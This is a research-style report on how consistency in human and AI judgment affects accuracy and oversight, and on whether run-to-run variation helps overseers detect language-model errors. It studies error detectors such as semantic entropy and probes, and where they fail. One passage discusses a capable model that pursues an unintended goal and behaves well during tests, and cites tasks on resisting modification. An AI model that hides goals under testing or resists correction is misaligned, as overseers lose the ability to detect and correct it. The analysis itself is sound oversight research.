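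|---|---|
| Best possible weights, found with hindsight | 0.46 |
| Actuarial formula | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model | 0.16 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, though usually by very little. Most of this advantage remained when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. The models were more accurate in 72% of those comparisons.

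### The lens model equation

An equation from earlier research on judgment, called the lens model equation, explains why the improvement was so small:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. It limits how well any such sum can do.
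- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the model of that judge. It is a rough measure of consistency, since someone who follows a complicated rule perfectly will also score below 1.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the judge's model and those of the best possible weighted sum. It is high when the judge weighs the cues well.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the judgments and in the truth. It reflects valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses.

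A model of a judge applies its weights perfectly consistently, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second half of the equation becomes zero, leaving G × Rₑ. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes the method as correcting people's inconsistent use of cues.

Goldberg found a G of 0.68, an Rₑ of 0.46, an Rₛ of 0.77 and a C of 0.08 for the typical psychologist. The model's accuracy should therefore be 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31, which matches the measured value. For the psychologist's own judgments, the first half of the equation gives 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the second half adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05, for a total of 0.29. The measured figure was 0.28, and the small difference arises because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people.

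Making the typical psychologist consistent thus gained about 0.07 but lost about 0.05 that came from valid pattern knowledge. G stayed the same because the model has the same weights as the person. Better weights could have raised the model from 0.31 to nearly 0.46, about five times the improvement from replacing the psychologist with the model.

The loss of pattern knowledge sometimes outweighs the gain in consistency. In one of the seven samples, with 181 patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical model only 0.13. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that models did better than judges overall, with clear exceptions. When psychologists and students estimated people's IQs from the Rorschach inkblot test, their judgments correlated with measured IQ more strongly than their models did, by 0.14 to 0.19. In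 such cases, a model may repeat an error that the person would have avoided.

Some exceptions depend on how researchers build the model. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, while models of the officers classified 72% correctly. A later analysis rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios before fitting the models, and 72% of the models were then more accurate than the officers they were based on.

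### Which mistakes survive

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of one psychologist. Both methods remove most of the day-to-day inconsistency, but only averaging lets the psychologists' individual peculiarities cancel out. If one psychologist relies too heavily on a certain score and another too little, their average may be about right, but a model of either one keeps that psychologist's mistake. In the terms of the book *Noise*, modelling one judge removes occasion noise and turns that judge's level and pattern noise into permanent bias.

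Replacing the group's average judgment with a model of it reduced accuracy slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model could remove little more, and it did not capture some of the group's knowledge of patterns.

The least accurate psychologist had a correlation of 0.14, and a perfectly consistent model of the same person reached only 0.16. If this psychologist had been the only one at a clinic, replacing them with the model would have produced consistent but nearly useless ratings. Averaging the ratings of several psychologists wouldn't have removed errors they all shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about some piece of information, a formula that imitates them will misuse it too.

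Without diagnoses to compare against, the clinic had no dependable way to choose a better psychologist to imitate. Rₛ was unrelated to accuracy among the 29 psychologists, so the most predictable one was no safer a choice than the least predictable. Agreement with the group was only slightly more useful. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the average did about as well as the average, but models of those who differed from it did either much better or much worse. These results from real experts support the premise that nobody can measure bias without reference answers.

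### What random weights reveal about consistency

If a model of a judge works by extracting the judge's expertise, its weights should be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974. They made formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. They generated 10,000 such formulas for each of five tasks. Dawes reports the average correlations with the right answers:

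| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

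Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights on the first two tasks and better on the next two. The judges' weights were clearly better only in the laboratory task, where people learned the right answer after every attempt. Equal weights did better than both on every task.

A weighted sum gives similar results under different weights, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. With two uncorrelated cues, for example, counting one twice as heavily gives scores that correlate 0.80 with those from counting the other twice as heavily. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features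 they had recorded did.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, isolated consistency more directly. They used data on 847 candidates for management jobs, each rated by psychologists on seven qualities and then overall. They simulated applying the same random positive weights to every candidate's seven ratings, and also drawing new random weights for each candidate. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

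| Method | Financial company | Food retailer, sample 1 | Food retailer, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum of the ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Keeping the weights the same roughly doubled the correlation. Random weights, applied consistently, beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs for the financial company and in every run for the food retailer.

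This result is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which an insurer gained no expected accuracy by picking one assessor at random and always using that assessor's figure. The researchers measured whether candidates were ranked correctly, while the insurer's accuracy depended on how far each figure was from the correct one. Suppose one candidate scores 4 on every quality and a better one scores 5. If the weights add up to 2 for both, their totals are 8 and 10, in the right order. If the better candidate's weights add up to only 1.5, that candidate gets 7.5 and falls behind. Using the same weights for everyone prevents this reversal. But it doesn't bring either total closer, on average, to what it should have been, because each candidate's range of possible totals is the same either way.

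Correlation is higher when judgments put cases in the right order, so it shows a large benefit from consistency. An employer choosing among applicants gets that benefit, but an insurer who has to pay the right amount on each claim may not. It is also unclear whether fixing a language model's seed has the same effect as fixing a formula's weights, since the same random draws could raise the estimate for one claim and lower it for another.

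### Fitting judgments and fitting outcomes

Only a formula fitted to outcomes can correct a bias that all the judges share. Suppose that all 48 underwriters at an insurer overestimate how often brick houses burn down. A model of one underwriter will set premiums for brick houses too high, and so will a model of the underwriters' average judgment. A formula fitted to actual fire losses can weight brick correctly. In the lens model equation, G is the correlation between the predictions of a linear model of the judge and those of a linear model of the outcomes. A formula fitted to judgments keeps the judges' G, whereas fitting to outcomes can push G towards 1.

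An ordinary regression with a constant term gives predictions whose average exactly equals the average of the figures it was fitted to. If an assessor's valuations are $10 too high on average, a model fitted to them will also be $10 too high on average across those cases. Correlations can't show this, because adding $10 to every valuation leaves a correlation unchanged. The psychologists' results are therefore evidence that a model keeps a judge's badly chosen weights, and the algebra shows that it also keeps the judge's average error.

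AI systems can also be fitted to either judgments or outcomes. Training a language model on its own majority answers fits it to its own judgments, while training it against reference answers fits it to outcomes. A system fitted to human decisions can reproduce discrimination in those decisions, as an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London did.

Relying on outcomes also has problems. According to Dawes, a regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. Some tasks have no measurable outcomes. In others, outcomes may be available only for the people whom earlier judges accepted, although the economist Bo Cowgill theorizes that noisy judges reduce this problem by sometimes accepting people they would usually reject.

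A recorded outcome may also be somebody else's opinion. The hiring study compared the psychologists' predictions with supervisors' ratings, and if the supervisors shared the psychologists' prejudices, a formula fitted to those ratings would reproduce them. This may partly explain why Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models of judges had a larger advantage in studies with objective outcomes than in those with subjective outcomes or test scores.

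### Could anyone find the remaining errors?

All these studies measured accuracy, but none tested whether an overseer could find the remaining errors, or whether finding them became harder once the output stopped varying. The researchers could identify mistakes because they already had the diagnoses, grades or job ratings to check against. Their results support premise 2, that removing variance leaves bias in place, but provide no evidence on premise 3, that overseers rely on variation to know where to look.

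The closest thing to evidence on premise 3 is an anecdote. Dawes knew of one place that had used the actuarial formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The hospital stopped using it because it made "obvious errors". If the staff were right, they had found mistakes in a perfectly consistent system without needing its output to vary, presumably because they knew things about their patients that weren't in the 11 scores. But the formula had been more accurate than each of the 29 psychologists in Goldberg's comparison, and the staff couldn't tell from noticing individual mistakes whether they would make fewer themselves.

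## Which AI errors vary between runs and which repeat

The hospital staff in Ann Arbor found the formula's mistakes because they knew their patients. Developers of language models can automate part of that work, because a model that is unsure of an answer often gives different ones when asked again. Consistency checks flag these disagreements, and an overseer can run them on any question without reference answers. The overseer loses more when the output stops varying if more of the model's errors used to vary between runs.

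### Semantic entropy

A consistency check can't simply compare texts, because a model may word the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, one of the best-known checks, compares meanings. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested a version that works like this:

1. Ask the model the question ten times at a temperature of 0.5, so that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Feynman was born in Queens" implies "Feynman was born in New York City", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these go into separate groups.
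3. Calculate the entropy of the groups. A high value means that the answers are scattered.

In its simplest form, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and says Canberra four times, Sydney three times, Melbourne twice and Perth once. The entropy is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.846. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 3.32.

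If the model says Sydney all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Ten answers of Canberra also give zero, so the score doesn't show which answer is correct.

Researchers have known about this weakness for years, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still lists it, along with the cost of running the model many times. The paper also describes a related method that looks for contradictions within a model's output. That method also misses errors, because many false statements don't contradict anything else the model wrote.

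### Errors that survive sixteen answers

To measure how common these unanimous mistakes are, Tan and colleagues collected the questions that each model got wrong at temperature zero, where its response is known as the greedy answer. For each question, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, they counted a "self-consistent error", which this report calls a repeated error. If any of the 15 differed in meaning, the error was variable.

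Whether an error counts as repeated therefore depends on the temperature. Suppose the answer is one token long, and the model gives a wrong token a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would be wrong only about 21% of the time. With the same model at 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to almost 99%, and all 15 would be wrong about 83% of the time. At temperature zero, leaving aside numerical differences, every error repeats.

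The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and four from Meta's Llama family. The questions came from SciQ, which covers science, and TriviaQA, which covers general trivia. Variable errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

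Larger models may repeat different mistakes from smaller ones even when the total stays steady. A larger model might correct some repeated errors while giving other wrong answers more consistently, as happened in the training experiments described earlier. Tan and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they suggest misconceptions that are common in the training data, or biases that arise when developers train the model on example answers.

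Some repeated "errors" may also be correct answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 medical questions and found 107 that every model missed. When the researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the official answers, it flagged 65 of the 107 (61%) as wrong, outdated or ambiguous, compared with 13% for questions on which the four leading models disagreed. The auditor may share some mistakes with the 12 models, and a question that 12 models miss isn't quite the same as an error that one model repeats. Still, a wrong reference answer would produce a repeated "error" that no improvement in the model could remove, which may explain part of the flat line in Tan and colleagues' results. They checked 300 grades by hand and found only one that differed from a human's, which supports their grading but wouldn't necessarily reveal a wrong reference answer.

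### How well the detectors did

The researchers then tested four types of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to give right answers more suspicious scores than wrong ones.

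Every detector was tested on two sets of answers for each model and dataset. The wrong answers were all variable errors in one set and all repeated errors in the other. Both sets had the same numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on variable errors | AUROC on repeated errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement among ten answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
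| Probability | The model's average log-probability for the tokens in its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | The model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | The model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |

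Semantic entropy had little chance of detecting the repeated errors, because it measures disagreement and the researchers had selected errors on which all 15 samples agreed. Its AUROC can easily fall below 0.5, the score for random guessing. Suppose every repeated error has an entropy of zero, as do 80% of the right answers, and the other 20% of right answers have higher entropy. If a random error is paired with a random right answer, the two tie 80% of the time, and the detector wrongly ranks the right answer as more likely to be an error the other 20% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is half of 0.8, or 0.40.

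This confirms that a consistency check can't catch unanimous mistakes, which is true by definition. The results for the other detectors are more informative because none of them compares repeated answers. The probability detector was still at a disadvantage, since the model must assign a high probability to an answer it gives 15 times out of 15. P(True) and the probes could have caught repeated errors, but they also did worse on them than on variable errors. In the model's own outputs and internal activations, repeated errors resemble right answers more than variable errors do.

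The probes nevertheless stayed well above chance. A probe is a small neural network trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. It needs only one answer, so it would work just as well on a system whose output never varied. On variable errors, the probe trained on the same dataset averaged 0.91, slightly better than semantic entropy at 0.88. An overseer who already had such a probe would therefore lose little if repeated runs always gave the same answer.

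This result is evidence against the premise that no practical signal can replace variation between runs. However, training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, and running one requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. Tan and colleagues improved the probe further by adding the internal activity of a second model.

The change in the mix of errors also matters, because a detector's AUROC on a mixture is the average of its scores on the two kinds, weighted by each kind's share. Suppose a small model makes 80 variable errors and 20 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 20 of each. If semantic entropy kept its average scores of 0.88 on variable errors and 0.46 on repeated ones, its AUROC would fall from about 0.80 on the small model to 0.67 on the larger one. The overseer would be worse at picking out the larger model's errors,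 even though there would be less than half as many.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern across models. It measured how consistently each model applied the same concept in related prompts, such as when producing an example and when judging one. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for benchmark scores. An organisation that assumes the most consistent model is the safest might therefore choose badly, at least in medicine.

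### Changing the prompt instead of rerunning it

Changing a prompt can expose disagreement between a model's answers that rerunning the same prompt would miss. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions. Depending on the dataset, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples before the question, or paraphrased the question. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different versions of a prompt give about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

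One question from Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and is being tested for Lyme disease. Two versions of Meta's Llama3-8B chose the wrong drug, and an ordinary benchmark would count the two errors as identical. When the researchers shuffled the options, the basic version changed its answer. The version Meta had further trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, every time.

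In this experiment, the researchers took the option to which each model assigned the highest probability instead of sampling an answer, so rerunning the same prompt would have given the same answer every time. But on Med-HALT, most of the larger models changed their answers to at least half of the questions when the prompt changed, while their overall accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, but the first changed its answers to about 60% of the questions and the second to 31%.

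Ganesh and colleagues sorted the errors by calculating the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer, and called a question consistent if that chance was at least 80%. With ten prompts, a question just meets this threshold when nine answers match and one differs, since 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree. This is more lenient than Tan and colleagues' rule, under which a single differing answer makes an error variable, but it is stricter in another way, because the error has to recur when the prompt changes.

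The kind of error depended heavily on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular myths and misconceptions, most errors were consistent. On Med-HALT, far more of them varied, as if the models were guessing. Wiki-FACTOR, which draws its questions from Wikipedia, fell in between. So short factual questions don't always produce repeated errors. For an error to repeat, the model needs to have learned a particular false answer, which is more likely when that answer is common in its training data.

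Ganesh and colleagues then tested four standard detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and compares them. For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores for right answers and for wrong ones, and used a statistical test to see whether the averages differed. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. They conclude that detectors detect consistency, "not correctness". Counting the tests that reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.05) gives a more qualified picture:

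| Benchmark | Errors | Detectors that separated right from wrong | Detectors that separated consistent from inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Mostly consistent | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Mixed | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | Many more inconsistent | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The detectors completely failed to separate right answers from wrong ones where most errors were consistent, and mostly succeeded elsewhere. This suggests that they detect correctness only indirectly, when wrong answers also tend to be inconsistent. The tests also show only that the averages differed, so a detector can pass and still be too weak to be useful on a single answer. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they used multiple-choice questions and fairly basic detectors. Most of the models were several years old.

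The researchers also gave the models a tool that looks up relevant Wikipedia passages before they answer. Overall, the models gave more answers that were consistently right. However, more errors went from consistent to inconsistent than the reverse, because the tool found different passages for different wordings of a question. The researchers regard this as a new source of unreliability, and for users it is. But an overseer who compares answers to several wordings can now detect some errors that were previously hidden.

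*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of current Australian clinical policy, shows why some short answers rarely change between runs. The researchers ran one model twice on the same material, and 276 of its 284 results agreed (97.2%). They also investigated wrong answers from ten models and could classify 153 of them. Of these, two thirds gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and only 12% gave a value that appeared in no rule at all. A model that learned the old rule from thousands of documents is unlikely to change its answer between runs.

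The researchers didn't report whether the outdated answers were the ones that stayed the same between runs. They did find that rewording a question changed the answers more than rerunning it. When the wording changed, the ten models gave consistent answers to between 67% and 93% of the questions, though this test used only 15 questions.

### Longer tasks

The errors look different when a model has to reason at length or carry out many steps. Hägele and colleagues, whose ensembling experiment showed that averaging leaves bias unchanged, also measured how much of a model's error comes from variance. They call this share "error-incoherence":

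error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

The measure is the variance divided by the total error, each summed over all the questions. A value of 0 means the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation around that average.

For a multiple-choice question, one version of the calculation gives the chosen option a score of 1 and the others 0, then compares these scores with the correct ones and adds up the squared differences. A few invented cases with four options show how it behaves:

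| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| The right option 90% of the time, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Pure guessing scores 50% because its average answer is still far from the truth. Models that are usually right and occasionally wrong have the highest values.

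The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included hard science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, real software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether the model would resist being changed. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. On SWE-bench, they recorded which of the software's tests each attempted fix passed, so two different fixes counted as the same result if they passed the same tests.

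On every task, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question that had longer or shorter reasoning than usual. Variance made up a considerably larger share of the error in the longer answers, although their accuracy was about the same. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced that share in most models.

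Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error that came from variance. The researchers compared models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate on every group. On easy questions, a smaller share of their error came from variance. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones.

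In a more artificial experiment with a similar result, researchers trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models came closer to that point on average, but the variation between their paths shrank more slowly with size.

### What a rising share of variance means

Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their conclusion drew a lot of criticism, some of which is relevant to overseers.

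One objection is that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the amount of error. If a model's squared bias falls from 10 to 5 and its variance stays at 10, the share rises from 50% to 67%. If instead the squared bias rises to 20 and the variance to 60, the share rises to 75%, even though the squared bias has doubled. An overseer therefore can't tell from the share alone how many repeated errors remain. A program that always prints the same wrong answer is fully coherent by this measure. Hägele and colleagues say they measure the composition of the error and not its size, but the word "incoherence" can easily lead readers to infer more from the results.

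Critics also argued that the paper overstated the effect of model size, since in many of the comparisons larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and coherence "inconsistent" and describe the result for long tasks as their most robust finding.

The questions, rather than the models, may explain that finding. Some questions may allow several plausible long arguments for different answers but only one plausible short argument. Long answers to those questions would then disagree more whichever model wrote them. Splitting the answers to each question by length doesn't rule this out, because the difference between short and long arguments would exist within a single question. So the study shows that long reasoning is correlated with variable errors, but not that length causes the variation. The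 correlation may still be enough to help an overseer decide where reruns are worth the money.

The broadest criticism concerned wrong goals. Critics doubted that exam failures caused by a lack of ability reveal anything about a capable model pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. Such a model might also behave well during tests. One reply is that consistently pursuing the wrong goal would show up as bias. This is true in principle, but only if the model pursues that goal during the test and there is a reference answer that shows the result is wrong.

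Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what people wanted. As models improve, the first part should shrink along with the variance, but the second has no tendency to shrink. The researchers worry that if developers specify the training objective badly, the second part "would come to dominate the error". They believe this was not a serious problem in their own tasks, since multiple-choice questions have definite right answers.

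In many real jobs, the model is trained toward a target that differs from what people want. Suppose an insurer wants fair payouts but trains a model to match its past payouts, which were 10% too low. As the model improves, its figures vary less between runs and settle around an amount that is 10% too low. When the insurer tests the model against past payouts, the measured error approaches zero. By then, almost all the remaining error is the same on every run, and these tests can't reveal it because the past payouts contain it too.

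### How much current models still vary

All the models in these studies are well behind the leading models of late 2026, but a benchmark from Google researchers suggests that models' answers still vary considerably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

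The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and given several tries, they had at least some success on every family. But when the researchers required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations, the top five averaged 85.8%. The best score was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between success within several tries and success on every try ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

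These figures probably overstate how often models give inconsistent answers to ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. They found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

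The gap also combines variation between runs with variation between versions of a question, so it doesn't show how many errors a simple rerun would reveal. The score doesn't record whether a model's wrong answers matched, either. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) has the same limitation, because it sorts questions by whether a model gets them right under every wording, some wordings or none. A model that never names Australia's capital correctly might always say Sydney, or it might say Sydney, Melbourne and Perth in turn. A consistency check would catch the error only if the answers varied.

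Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* compares AI agents, which carry out longer tasks through a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a flight booking. It found that agents often fail to repeat a success on a task they can solve. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders.

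### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger, whereas Hägele and colleagues warn that variable errors may dominate in capable systems. The two claims are mostly compatible. Tan and colleagues used short trivia and science questions, many of which were easy for the larger models. On the easiest MMLU questions, Hägele and colleagues also found that the share of error due to variance falls as models grow. The difference appears on hard questions that need long reasoning, which Tan and colleagues didn't test.

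The two studies also distinguish variable errors from systematic ones differently. Suppose a model gives the same wrong option in 14 of 15 samples and the right option once. Tan and colleagues count this as a variable error because one sample differed. Under the squared-difference calculation used in the table above, 93% of the error is bias and 7% is variance. A consistency check that requires unanimity would catch the error with all 15 samples, but with only three it would miss it about 80% of the time.

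Length probably matters because runs can diverge at every step. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of going differently from usual, about 63% of runs will contain at least one unusual step. Some of those steps will be harmless, and the model may notice and correct others, but some will change the result. A one-word answer gives runs very few chances to diverge, so a model that has thoroughly learned the wrong word will give it almost every time. Short questions can also produce variable errors when the model has learned nothing definite, as Med-HALT illustrates.

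This affects what an organisation loses by making output constant. If a model answers short questions about clinical rules and already gives the same answer 97% of the time, the overseer loses very little, because reruns were revealing few errors. But when an agent spends an hour repairing software, many of its failures would have differed between runs, and holding the settings constant hides that evidence without improving the typical repair. Tan and colleagues' procedure partly avoids this loss in both cases by giving the user the fixed greedy answer while the overseer samples other answers that the user doesn't see.

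But reruns are harder to use on long tasks. They take more compute, and, as with averaging, an agent often can't undo its first attempt. Successful runs also differ, just as two programmers can fix the same bug with different code. SWE-bench deals with this by comparing test results instead of code, but somebody had to write those tests, which serve as reference answers.

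## How people monitor a system that behaves consistently

Automated consistency checks examine the thousandth answer as thoroughly as the first, but many overseers are people with other work to do. An insurance manager who approves an AI's payouts between phone calls may stop reading them closely if nothing ever looks odd. Run-to-run variance could then help by keeping the manager alert, a benefit that calculations of noise and bias leave out. The best-known experiment on this kind of alertness used a flight simulator.

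### Automation that fails at a steady rate

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants managed the fuel and did a manual tracking task, continually correcting the position of something that drifted, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to notice when it did.

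The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. Reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant-reliability routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. The constant condition included people whose routine was always poor, so the result doesn't just mean that people relax around good automation.

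Constant reliability made failures harder to detect only when participants had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their sole task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the systems' reliability changed.

Under the 1993 definition, constant reliability means a steady error rate, which is different from deterministic output. A routine that misses one malfunction in five all afternoon has constant reliability, even if nobody can predict which ones it will miss. A deterministic claims model, which always returns the same output for the same claim, has variable reliability if it is right on 95% of claims in a quiet month and 70% after a storm brings in claims of a kind it handles badly. A model whose answers change from run to run may still have the same overall error rate for years.

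The experiment therefore gives only indirect support to the premise that overseers rely on variation. It shows that changes in how often a system fails can affect how well busy people monitor it, but not that different answers to the same input have that effect. A manager who sees one output per claim would see those differences only if two nearly identical claims happened to arrive close together.

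### Not looking, and going along

A person can miss an AI's error by not looking at it, or by looking at it and accepting it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both problems. Complacency arises when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one. Automation bias arises when people use an imperfect decision aid. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem that the aid didn't flag, and commission errors, where a person follows bad advice.

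A claims adjuster is complacent if they approve a batch without opening the files, and shows automation bias if they read in a file that a pipe burst but still accept the model's verdict of "flood damage."

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. An insurer therefore can't assume that a veteran adjuster or a second reviewer will make up for any loss of alertness.

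The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems and gives attention a central role in both. To reduce complacency, output variation would have to make a busy person look. A person affected by automation bias may already be looking, so variation would have to make them doubt the answer, which probably requires showing them more than one. Most experiments with language models test this second effect, because participants have a single question in front of them and no competing work.

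### Seeing more than one answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then try the same questions again with follow-up prompts. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong answers. Some said they grew more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times and less confident when it changed its answer.

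One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and got the question right. This fits the premise that inconsistent answers help people detect errors, but it is only one case, and the participant had been asked to concentrate on the question.

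Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, gave each of 19 people at a university one question and showed them both a single GPT-4 answer and sets of ten. They found no statistically significant effects on ratings of trust, workload or how human the model seemed, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect. In interviews, some participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy, and one said the overlap made the model feel "pretty reliable". Another took the differences between answers as evidence that the model knew a lot.

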